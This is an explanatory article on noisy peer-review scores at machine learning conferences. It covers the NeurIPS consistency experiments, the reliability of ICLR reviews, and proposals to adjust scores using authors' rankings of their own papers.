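# Noisy peer-review scores at machine learning conferences and the use of authors' own rankings to correct them

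## How does a machine learning conference turn reviews into decisions?

In peer review, other researchers judge a piece of work before it is published. In machine learning, most of this happens at large annual conferences rather than in journals. The best known are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each sends every paper to a few reviewers, who write comments and give the paper a score. The scores are noisy. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and a different set of reviewers might have led to a different decision.

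Since 2021, the statistician Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania and his collaborators have worked on a remedy for noisy review scores. Many authors submit several papers to the same conference, and they can rank their own papers from best to worst (a self-ranking) before they see any reviews. The conference can use the self-ranking to correct the reviewers' scores or to decide which papers need a second look.

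### One paper's route through NeurIPS

NeurIPS set a May 6 deadline for full papers for its 2026 conference and promised authors a decision on September 24. Authors upload up to nine pages of main text, with their names removed, to OpenReview, the website on which the whole process runs. NeurIPS (2026) describes the next steps in its main-track handbook.

Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and the organisers use those bids to help match papers to reviewers. A reviewer can abuse bidding by requesting a friend's paper as part of a deal, so the NeurIPS 2025 program chairs, who run the whole review process, relied less on bids and more on OpenReview's own matching system. They write in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that this likely introduced different types of noise. A reviewer who receives a paper outside their field should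 tell the area chair right away. The area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, finds replacements for missing reviewers and recommends whether to accept or reject each paper.

Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, marks it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A 3 is a borderline reject and a 4 is a borderline accept, so there is no neutral score, and reviewers should use these two scores sparingly. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty). Scales differ between conferences and years (ICML 2023 used 1 to 10), but a paper's raw score is always the plain average of its reviewers' overall scores.

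Next the area chair assesses the reviews and the paper in an initial meta-review. In it, the area chair tells the authors that the paper is likely to be rejected, lists the questions that acceptance depends on, or, for relatively few papers, says that only minor clarifications remain. The authors reply with a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review, which may include new results, but they may not upload a new version of the paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper together, and afterwards the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors.

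Reviewers can revise their scores during the rebuttal and discussion, so studies distinguish pre-rebuttal from post-rebuttal scores. Reviewers sometimes change a score without changing their minds about the paper. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the back-and-forth with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

Finally, the area chair revises the meta-review to include a recommendation and discusses it with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The senior area chairs settle the harder cases with the program chairs. In 2025 the main track had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs for 21,575 papers, or about 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair. That is too many for a senior area chair to read closely in a few weeks, and NeurIPS asks them to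 concentrate on borderline papers, split reviews and recommendations that go against the reviewers.

### How much the average counts

Officially, a paper's scores do not determine whether it is accepted. NeurIPS tells area chairs "Don't focus too much on the scores" and asks them to read the comments instead. It also warns that a reviewer's confidence score may mainly reflect personality. An area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, but should then justify the decision as thoroughly as in a full review.

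In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call review scores "the single most important factor" in acceptance decisions. At ICML 2023, where scores ranged from 1 to 10, the mean score after rebuttal was 4.32 for rejected papers, 5.93 for papers accepted as posters (the ordinary form of acceptance), 6.82 for papers accepted for a talk, and 7.72 for the six award winners.

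Those averages don't prove that area chairs followed the scores. A reviewer who finds a broken proof describes it in the comments and also gives a low score, so an area chair who never looked at the scores would reject the paper too. But there are other reasons to think the average score itself influences decisions. OpenReview displays it prominently, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rejoinder*, their reply to commentators on the ICML experiment, that it anchors attention. NeurIPS also told its area chairs in 2023 to explain any decision that went against the score threshold.

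The average score is a strong default, but a determined area chair can overturn it, and conferences rarely apply a pure cutoff. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found serious problems that the reviewers had missed. They checked many of the outliers by hand, though not all. An error of half a point can decide the outcome for a paper near the acceptance boundary, though not for one that every reviewer loved or hated. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.52%) in 2025, so many papers were near that boundary.

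### More papers than experienced reviewers

Submissions to ICML grew from 1,676 in 2017 to 12,107 in 2025, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025). They more than doubled to 26,600 in 2026, making ICML the largest machine learning conference up to then. NeurIPS passed it within months, with 30,709 valid main-track submissions, of which it accepted 7,899 (25.7%), according to 网易's *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026), a report from the opening ceremony on the Chinese news portal NetEase.

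| Year | ICML submissions | NeurIPS submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,676 | 3,240 |
| 2023 | 6,538 | 12,343 |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 21,575 |
| 2026 | 26,600 | 30,709 |

The number of experienced reviewers can't grow as fast as the conferences, because experience takes years. Anyone who had already published and reviewed at ICML several times by 2026 must have started when it was much smaller. Conferences fill the gap with newcomers. Su and colleagues say conferences rely on graduate and even undergraduate students, many of whom have never published at the conference they review for. In 2025 NeurIPS had to recruit more of its area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more of them were new to the job. The field also draws people from backgrounds as different as statistical physics and psychology. On new topics, even experienced reviewers may struggle because the community of experts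 is still forming.

One response is to make authors review. Under the ICML 2026 rules, described by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, authors must nominate a qualified reviewer for every paper, and anyone with four or more papers must serve in some role. This ties the number of reviewers to the number of papers but doesn't make reviewers more experienced. Another response is to save reviewers' time. NeurIPS 2026 offered volunteers an OpenAI model as a reviewing assistant. According to 网易, those who used it spent about an hour less on average, and area chairs' ratings of review quality showed no statistically significant difference. Those ratings don't show whether the scores were any more or less accurate.

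One benefit of the large number of submissions is that many authors now have several papers to compare. Su and colleagues count 18,535 authors at ICML 2023, of whom 4,505 (24.3%) had two or more submissions. At least one of these authors appeared on 5,035 of the 6,538 papers (77.0%). This share is much higher because most papers have several authors, only one of whom needs another submission, and because some authors submitted many papers, including 508 with at least five, 74 with at least ten, and seven with twenty or more. A conference that collects self-rankings, as ICML 2026 did to flag papers for area chairs, could therefore learn something about roughly three quarters of its papers.

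### True value plus noise

Statisticians who study review scores usually start from a very simple model:

score = true value + noise

Suppose paper A has a true value of 6.0 on a ten-point scale and paper B has 5.5. Three reviewers give A scores of 7, 5 and 4, with noise of +1, −1 and −2, which average to a raw score of 5.33. Three other reviewers give B scores of 6, 7 and 5, with noise of +0.5, +1.5 and −0.5, for a raw score of 6.0. B therefore looks clearly better to the conference, although A has the higher true value.

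Suppose that single scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. Averaging over *n* independent reviewers divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so an average of three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.87, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.22. If the noise follows a bell curve, B comes out ahead of A about 34% of the time. With twelve reviewers per paper, this would still happen about 21% of the time, and twelve reviews for each paper at ICML 2026 would have meant about 319,000 reviews. Real conferences have measured how much decisions vary by sending papers to two committees. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, as Su and colleagues summarise it, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

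"Noise" in this model covers several things, including chance events such as a reviewer being tired, misreading a table, or reading the paper straight after a brilliant one.

Some of the noise in review scores comes from reviewers who are consistently harsh or lenient. A harsh reviewer might take a point off every paper. To an author this looks like chance, but in principle the conference could detect the pattern and add the point back. This is hard in practice because each reviewer sees very few papers, and a low average over four papers may mean that the reviewer is harsh or that the papers are weak. At NeurIPS 2025, each reviewer would have seen about three to five papers, assuming three to five reviews per paper. Constant harshness doesn't change how a reviewer orders papers, since someone who would otherwise have given a 6 and a 4 now gives a 5 and a 3. For this reason the statisticians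 Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi, whose comments Su and colleagues discuss in the rejoinder, propose asking reviewers for rankings as well.

Some disagreement between reviewers isn't error. Half of all reviewers might care most about novelty and give a certain paper an 8, while the other half care most about rigor and give it a 3. With more reviewers, the average would approach 5.5, a score that none of them gave. Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang, also commenting on the ICML experiment, suggest judging papers on several axes. Su and colleagues agree that one number may not capture everything of scientific value, since a paper can be flawed but unusually creative, or rigorous but incremental. NeurIPS tries to prevent some of these clashes by having authors declare a type of contribution, such as theory or a negative result, and telling reviewers how to interpret the criteria for each type.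 The simple model still counts a clash of standards as noise, because the paper's score depends on which standards its three reviewers happen to hold. An area chair can see the clash by reading the comments, but not by looking at the average score.

### What "true value" and "calibration" mean

The "true value" in these studies is the expected review score, the average that a paper would get from a very large number of reviewers from the same pool. Researchers use it because they can estimate it from reviews, whereas they can't look up a paper's scientific merit. Most papers have several reviews, so Su and colleagues, using the ICML 2023 data, take one of a paper's scores at random and check it against the average of the remaining scores, which stands in for the expected score.

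The expected score depends on the reviewers as well as the paper. If most of the reviewer pool shares a prejudice, the expected score includes it, and adding reviewers makes the estimate more precise without removing the prejudice. NeurIPS cautions area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment. The same paper's expected score can also change if next year's pool includes more students or reviewers with different tastes.

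Review scores can diverge from a paper's later influence, which citations roughly measure. Su and colleagues followed ICML 2023 submissions for 16 months and compared higher- and lower-scored papers by the same authors, using post-rebuttal scores. Among accepted papers, the higher-scored ones averaged 25.58 citations and the lower-scored ones 17.64. Among rejected papers, the averages were 9.99 and 9.15. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had a post-rebuttal score of only 5. This evidence is limited because citations reflect popularity as well as merit, and because the study used actual scores from about three reviewers per paper, whose noise would weaken the correlation with citations even if the expected score predicted them well. In this literature, a more accurate score is one closer to what the whole pool of reviewers would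 have given, and these results are still a good reason not to equate that with better science.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Authors' forecasts are calibrated if, of the papers they give a 70% chance of acceptance, about 70% get in. Su and colleagues call review scores "calibrated" when they have been adjusted using extra information, such as a self-ranking. NeurIPS chairs use the word in a related way, for bringing different area chairs' decisions to a common standard. "Score adjustment" is a less confusing name for changing the scores. An author can be bad at forecasting and still useful for score adjustment. For example, someone who gives their three papers chances of 95%, 90% and 85%, when the real chances are 40%, 30% and 20%, is far too confident but has ranked the papers correctly.

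## How much do scores and decisions depend on who the reviewers are?

The most direct way to measure this is to have two separate committees review the same papers. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, and both times each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. More recent studies of ICLR suggest that reviewers' initial scores have since become less predictive of what other reviewers would think.

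### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random but divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee, and NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166 with two decisions.

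| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44. If each had picked that many at random, they would have disagreed on about 64 papers (39%) and accepted about 11 of the same papers. The committees agreed clearly more often than chance would predict, but they still disagreed often.

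Acceptances were less consistent than rejections. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted (49%), and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted (50%). A paper that one committee rejected had only about a 17% chance of being accepted by the other. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers has far more rejections than acceptances, so the same split decisions make up a large share of its acceptances but a small share of its rejections.

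Before the results came out, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median public forecast was around 30%. The overall rate was in line with these forecasts, but the turnover in the accepted list was surprising. The turnover figure is also less certain, because it is based on only about 40 accepted papers per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would keep between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The area chairs also knew which papers were in the experiment and may have treated them a little more kindly.

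### The 2021 repeat

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment as program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, which had 9,122 submissions. They chose 10% of the papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random between two copies of the paper. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. This time the area chairs didn't know about the second copy either. Authors learned of it just before the first reviews came out, and the program chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently.

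At that point 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with 35.1% if they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, including 99 that both accepted. On average, the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted.

The drop in disagreement from 26% to 23% comes from how withdrawn papers were counted, not from more consistent reviewing. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after reading the reviews, and these count as agreements because both copies left the process. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and finds 203 disagreements among the remaining 764 papers, or 26.6%, which is almost the same as in the first experiment. Random decisions on those 764 papers would have produced about 39% disagreement.

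After the decisions, the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of the same paper and asked for their opinion. They received replies about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the replies, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

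Area chairs could also mark a recommendation as one that the conference might move up or down a level. If such near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Authors' behaviour may have distorted the results slightly. Some put more work into answering the more promising set of reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. NeurIPS accepted just two of those 50. It accepted nearly every paper with a split decision, so these cases can explain very few of the 203 splits. Smaller differences in effort may have affected others.

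### Why a stricter conference would be more arbitrary

The committees agreed even less on which papers were the best. NeurIPS selects a small share of its accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first summary of the results, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported that each committee rejected 13 of the papers that the other recommended as spotlights, out of 25 in one case and 23 in the other. The rejection rate was similar for papers that the other committee accepted as ordinary posters, at 51%. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three papers in common.

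Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' "up or down" marks to work out what would happen at other acceptance rates.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers missing from the other committee's list | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
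| Also rejected papers that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Chance explains part of this pattern, since two committees that each pick 3% of papers at random will almost never pick the same ones. But a stricter conference also improves less on random choice. The share of accepted papers missing from the other committee's list was 35% lower than under random choice at the actual acceptance rate, but only 8% lower for talks and spotlights.

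This happens because a very high average score usually takes luck as well as merit, and a paper that was lucky with one committee usually won't be as lucky with the other. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. If scores follow a bell curve, a paper that one committee puts two standard deviations above the average will typically be only about 1.2 above it with the other. That would probably put it in the top 23% again, which starts about 0.75 standard deviations above the average, but not in the top 3%, which starts at about 1.9.

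By the same calculation, two committees that chose their top 3% purely by score would agree on about a quarter of their choices. The actual committees shared fewer, only three papers. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The people who choose talks and spotlights may also consider whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is harder to agree on.

Raising the acceptance rate to 34.4% would reduce the share of accepted papers missing from the other list, but the share expected by chance would fall in proportion, so the improvement over chance would stay at 35%.

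### How much of a score belongs to the reviewer?

To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Cortes and Lawrence treated each review score as the sum of three parts. The first is the same for everyone who reviews the paper. The second is the same for every paper that a reviewer scores, and it is negative for a harsh reviewer. The third is whatever remains. They assumed that each part follows a bell curve and estimated how much each one varies, using about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers.

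The variances (squared standard deviations) were 1.28 for the shared view, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. Leniency made up only about 9% of the total, and about half of the rest was opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

Cortes and Lawrence call the two halves "objective" and "subjective", but the evidence doesn't fully support these names. A prejudice shared by all reviewers would count as "objective". The "subjective" half includes misread tables as well as differences in taste, and nobody can separate these using scores alone.

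Individual opinion may also account for more than half. Suppose that the shared view has variance *P* and individual opinion has variance *E*. If reviewers judge independently, the average of *k* reviewers has variance *P* + *E*/*k*, because their individual opinions partly cancel out. The correlation between the averages of two separate committees is then

*P* / (*P* + *E*/*k*)

The 2014 variances predict a correlation of 1.28/2.55, or 0.50, between the scores of two single reviewers, and 0.75 between the average scores of two groups of three. The committees had at least three reviewers per paper, so their actual correlation, 0.55, should be compared with 0.75, and it is much lower. Cortes and Lawrence instead compare it with 0.50 and conclude that the two are consistent. Their simulation of a conference with three reviewers per paper also predicted more agreement than the experiment found.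 In the simulation, a second committee would keep a little over 60% of accepted papers, while the real one kept half, though that difference is within the margin of error.

Discussion between reviewers could explain the difference. Reviewers often agree more after discussing a paper. Huang points out that anyone who fits a model to the final scores will attribute this agreement to the paper, although another committee would have had a different discussion. Huang instead uses the correlation of 0.586 between the 2021 committees to estimate a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.32 between single reviewers. On that estimate, about 70% of the variation in scores, including differences in leniency, depends on the reviewer.

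### What has changed at ICLR

The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a decision at a large machine learning conference. To study more recent years, researchers have used reviews from ICLR, which publishes them for both rejected and accepted papers.

*DeepInstructor* (2026) compares about 112,000 pairs of ICLR reviews, each pair for the same paper, on a scale like the one ICLR used in 2026 (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10). The two reviewers gave the same score in 34% of pairs, were one step (2 points) apart in 46%, and were at least two steps apart in 20%. In just over half the papers, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 4 points.

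These gaps matter more if the papers are close in quality. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, therefore estimated the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, using scores from before the discussion or early in it. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average scores, and reran it with new reviewers.

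| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that new reviewers would keep | Rejected papers among the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

The "best" papers here are those with the highest expected review scores. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth in 2027 had a one in four chance of rejection.

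Reviewers of the same ICLR paper didn't disagree more in 2025 than in 2023, although the 2025 NeurIPS chairs warned that growth makes reviewing noisier. The variance among a paper's scores fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) also finds a steady spread from 2022 to 2025, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. With four reviewers, that leaves an error of about 0.6 points in a paper's average score.

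But the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49 over the same two years. Scores of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all scores, while scores of 5, just below the acceptance threshold, became more common. With more papers bunched around the threshold, the same amount of disagreement between reviewers changes more decisions. It isn't clear whether fewer submissions stood out or reviewers became more reluctant to give high scores.

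The larger drop in 2027 came mostly from changes to the review process. Papers had about 3.1 reviews each instead of 3.9, and reviewers chose from four scores instead of six. With so few possible averages, 21% of the simulated papers tied at the acceptance cutoff. The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by expected review score fell from 63.9% to 58.5%, and Arbuzov and colleagues attribute 4.7 of those 5.4 points to fewer reviews and the coarser scale. Their 2027 data come from November 6, early in the discussion period, so later reviews could reduce the loss.

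### Does discussion make decisions more reliable?

ICLR makes its decisions after rebuttal and discussion, and the pattern is different in the final scores. In the final scores from 2017 to 2025, Huang found no significant trend in the share of variation that comes from differences between papers, which ranged from 38% to 58%. Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores either. In 2025, among papers that authors didn't withdraw, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards.

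Reviewers may be moving closer to each other during discussion without moving closer to what another committee would think. In 2025, reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. Reviewers whose score was more than 2.5 points below the average of the others raised it about half the time, while those whose score was at least that far above the average lowered it about 5% of the time.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores in this pattern without learning anything new about the papers. The correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Greater agreement after discussion is therefore poor evidence that decisions have improved. The simulation doesn't prove that discussion makes decisions worse, because real reviewers do learn from rebuttals, which may correct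 a misunderstanding or add a missing experiment.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers a better test because it had a second committee for comparison. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Authors' uneven effort on the two copies may have hidden some improvement, but there is little sign in these figures that discussion brought the separate committees closer together.

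For the same reason, estimates based on final scores probably overstate how consistent conferences are. Huang estimates that a second committee of four reviewers would have rejected about 34% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2025. For the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Huang's method predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Allowing for some randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%, so convergence among reviewers may not be the only reason for the gap.

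### What more reviewers would and wouldn't fix

Adding reviewers would reduce the noise that is independent between reviewers, with diminishing returns. At the level of agreement that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR 2027, two committees' average scores would correlate at about 0.42 with three reviewers each, 0.59 with six and 0.74 with twelve.

Each extra review takes as much reviewer time as the last. Giving every ICLR 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or roughly fifty working years at three hours per review. In the simulation, these extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

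Adding reviewers wouldn't remove a bias that they all share, such as one against unfashionable subjects. In the formula above, *E*/*k* approaches zero as *k* grows, but the shared bias is part of *P*, which stays the same. Two committees with this bias would also make the same mistake, which an experiment like the NeurIPS ones would count as consistency. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly, but only because both choose papers by the number of references.

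Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found that papers with the same ICLR score have very different chances of acceptance depending on their research area. Reviewers in some areas may be harsher, with area chairs making up for it, or area chairs may set different standards in different areas. Adding more reviewers from the same area wouldn't solve either problem.

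### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They adjusted the scores for each reviewer's leniency and used the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so there was no sign of a relationship. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but statistically clear. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the strongest. Even so, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

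The result for accepted papers needs some caution because most of them had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. But two other ratings of the same papers correlated more strongly with citations. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a clearly written paper makes its reviewers more confident and is also more likely to attract citations.

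### Legitimate disagreement

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, call disagreement inevitable when people with different backgrounds and standards assess the same work. Disagreement can even be useful, because a paper that one committee wrongly rejects then has a reasonable chance elsewhere. If all committees made the same mistakes, a certain kind of paper might never get published. Lawrence concludes in a later talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, that "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". Of the 680 rejected papers that he and Cortes traced, 427 had appeared in other venues.

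This is a good argument against aiming for perfect agreement, but it doesn't make individual decisions any less arbitrary. A theory paper that happens to go to three reviewers with little interest in theory may be rejected when three others would have accepted it, even if every reviewer is reasonable. This affects young researchers most, because they have few papers over which luck can even out. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences.

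They also suggest that reviewers score qualities such as rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the program committee decide how much each one counts. This would remove one source of disagreement while leaving reviewers free to differ about the paper itself. Reviewers already give separate marks on today's NeurIPS form, but each reviewer still decides how to weigh originality against rigour in the overall score.

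## Do authors know which of their papers are better?

A reviewer sees only the finished paper and may spend about three hours on it. Its authors have worked on it for months and know how many experiments failed before one succeeded, whether the main result disappears under slightly different settings, which step of a proof still worries them, and whether another conference has rejected the paper.

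*How to Find Fantastic Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) argues that authors can also judge the long-term promise of their own papers better than reviewers can. Junior reviewers on tight deadlines may be more impressed by a rise in test accuracy from 91% to 92% than by an idea whose value will take years to show.

Authors don't know everything about their own papers either. Few authors would knowingly submit a wrong proof, so a reviewer who finds an error usually knows something the authors don't. The same goes for a reviewer who remembers an earlier paper with the same idea.

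In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su write that authors usually know their own papers best but are often reluctant to share their relative preferences truthfully. An author who wants a paper accepted has a reason to praise it. Asking authors to rank their papers instead of grading them removes only some of this temptation. Su and colleagues agree with their commentators that authors may favour a paper on which they are first author, or one by a student about to graduate.

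Two large surveys asked authors about their papers, with a promise that the answers would not affect decisions. These surveys are the best evidence of what authors know when they have little reason to lie.

### The NeurIPS 2021 survey

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, surveyed authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, which also sent some of its papers to two committees. Four days after the submission deadline, they asked each author to estimate the probability that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers, and reminded them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

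Authors with more than one submission also ranked their papers by scientific contribution. They could declare ties but were asked to do so sparingly. Unlike the forecast of what reviewers would do, the ranking reflects the author's own opinion, so an author could rank a paper first and still expect NeurIPS to reject it.

Rastogi and colleagues told authors that no reviewer, area chair or co-author would see their answers, and asked them not to discuss the survey with each other. The researchers received 9,907 forecasts, about 27% of those possible, for 6,278 of the 9,034 submissions. Authors with several papers supplied 36% of the possible ranks.

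After the first reviews came out, authors could also say whether the reviews had changed their opinion of their own paper. They reported a change in about half of the 4,435 responses. Even for papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors reported a better opinion in over 30% of responses. The response rate was only 12%, and accepted papers were overrepresented, but many authors evidently hadn't made up their minds about the value of their work before submitting it.

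### How optimistic were the forecasts?

The median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance, and the mean was 67.7%. More than 5% of forecasts were for a 100% chance, and fewer than 15% were below 40%. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of all submissions, and 27% of the forecasts concerned papers that it accepted, so the respondents didn't have unusually strong papers.

Authors' forecasts of acceptance were quite well calibrated up to 35%. Above that, they had no correlation with the actual acceptance rate, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to get in than one given 50%.

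Selection might explain some of this optimism. Authors may never submit papers they underrate but probably will submit those they overrate, so submitted papers should include more overestimates than underestimates. Rastogi and colleagues also suggest that some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers or co-authors.

The researchers compared groups of authors using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if NeurIPS accepts the paper and 0.49 if it doesn't. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, forecasting 25% for every paper gives an average score of 0.1875, while forecasting 50% for every paper gives 0.25 whatever the acceptance rate.

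The average was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, a small but statistically significant difference. It was 0.36 for authors NeurIPS had invited to review and 0.33 for those invited to be area chairs or senior area chairs, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. All four groups would have done better by answering 50% for every paper, and even those invited to be chairs were far too optimistic about their own work.

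This optimism also appears outside machine learning. Rastogi and colleagues cite a survey of 60 authors at an Australasian engineering education conference, in which 75% rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings.

### Wrong level, right order

An overconfident author can still rank their papers correctly. Suppose an author gives papers A, B and C a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of acceptance, when their real chances are 35%, 25% and 15%. The order is correct, but the forecasts would have an average Brier score of about 0.39, close to the scores in the survey.

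A conference could use past data to correct the level of authors' forecasts. The simplest way is to multiply every forecast by the same factor. At NeurIPS 2021, the average forecast was 67.7% and the acceptance rate was 25.8%, so the factor would be about 0.38. Another way is to replace each forecast with the acceptance rate of past papers that had the same forecast. In the 2021 data, that rate was roughly a quarter for any forecast above 35%.

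| Paper | Author's forecast | Real chance | Forecast × 0.38 | Past acceptance rate for this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% | 34% | 25% |
| B | 70% | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Average Brier score | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Both corrections remove nearly all of the avoidable error, because nearly all of it was in the overall level of the scores. But the lookup leaves the three papers tied, so it loses the author's correct ordering.

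Authors may use the forecast scale differently, so forecasts could be useless for comparing papers across the conference and still useful for comparing one author's papers. An optimist might give three papers 95%, 85% and 75%, while a more cautious author gives 75%, 65% and 55% to three papers that are just as good. Papers with a forecast of 75% then include the optimist's worst and the cautious author's best. Across thousands of authors, differences in optimism could hide most of the relationship between forecasts and outcomes, even if every author ranked their own papers correctly.

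Correcting for each author's optimism would require a record of that author's earlier forecasts, which a student with two submissions doesn't have. Authors would also inflate any forecast that counted towards a decision. A ranking doesn't require a record of earlier forecasts, because being equally optimistic about all their papers doesn't change the order an author puts them in.

In a summary for Communications of the ACM, the survey's organisers suggest that conferences and research mentors try to correct authors' expectations before each conference. That could spare students some disappointment, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which of a student's two papers is better.

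### How often do authors and reviewers pick different papers?

Authors mostly expected reviewers to share their preferences. When an author ranked one of their papers above another and estimated different chances of acceptance at NeurIPS for the two, they gave the higher-ranked paper the better chance 92.6% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues compared authors' rankings with NeurIPS's decisions. They looked at roughly 3,300 pairs of papers in which an author had ranked one of their papers above the other and NeurIPS had accepted only one. NeurIPS accepted the lower-ranked paper in 34% of the pairs, compared with the 50% that random rankings would have produced. The result was very similar when the researchers ordered the papers by the authors' forecasts instead.

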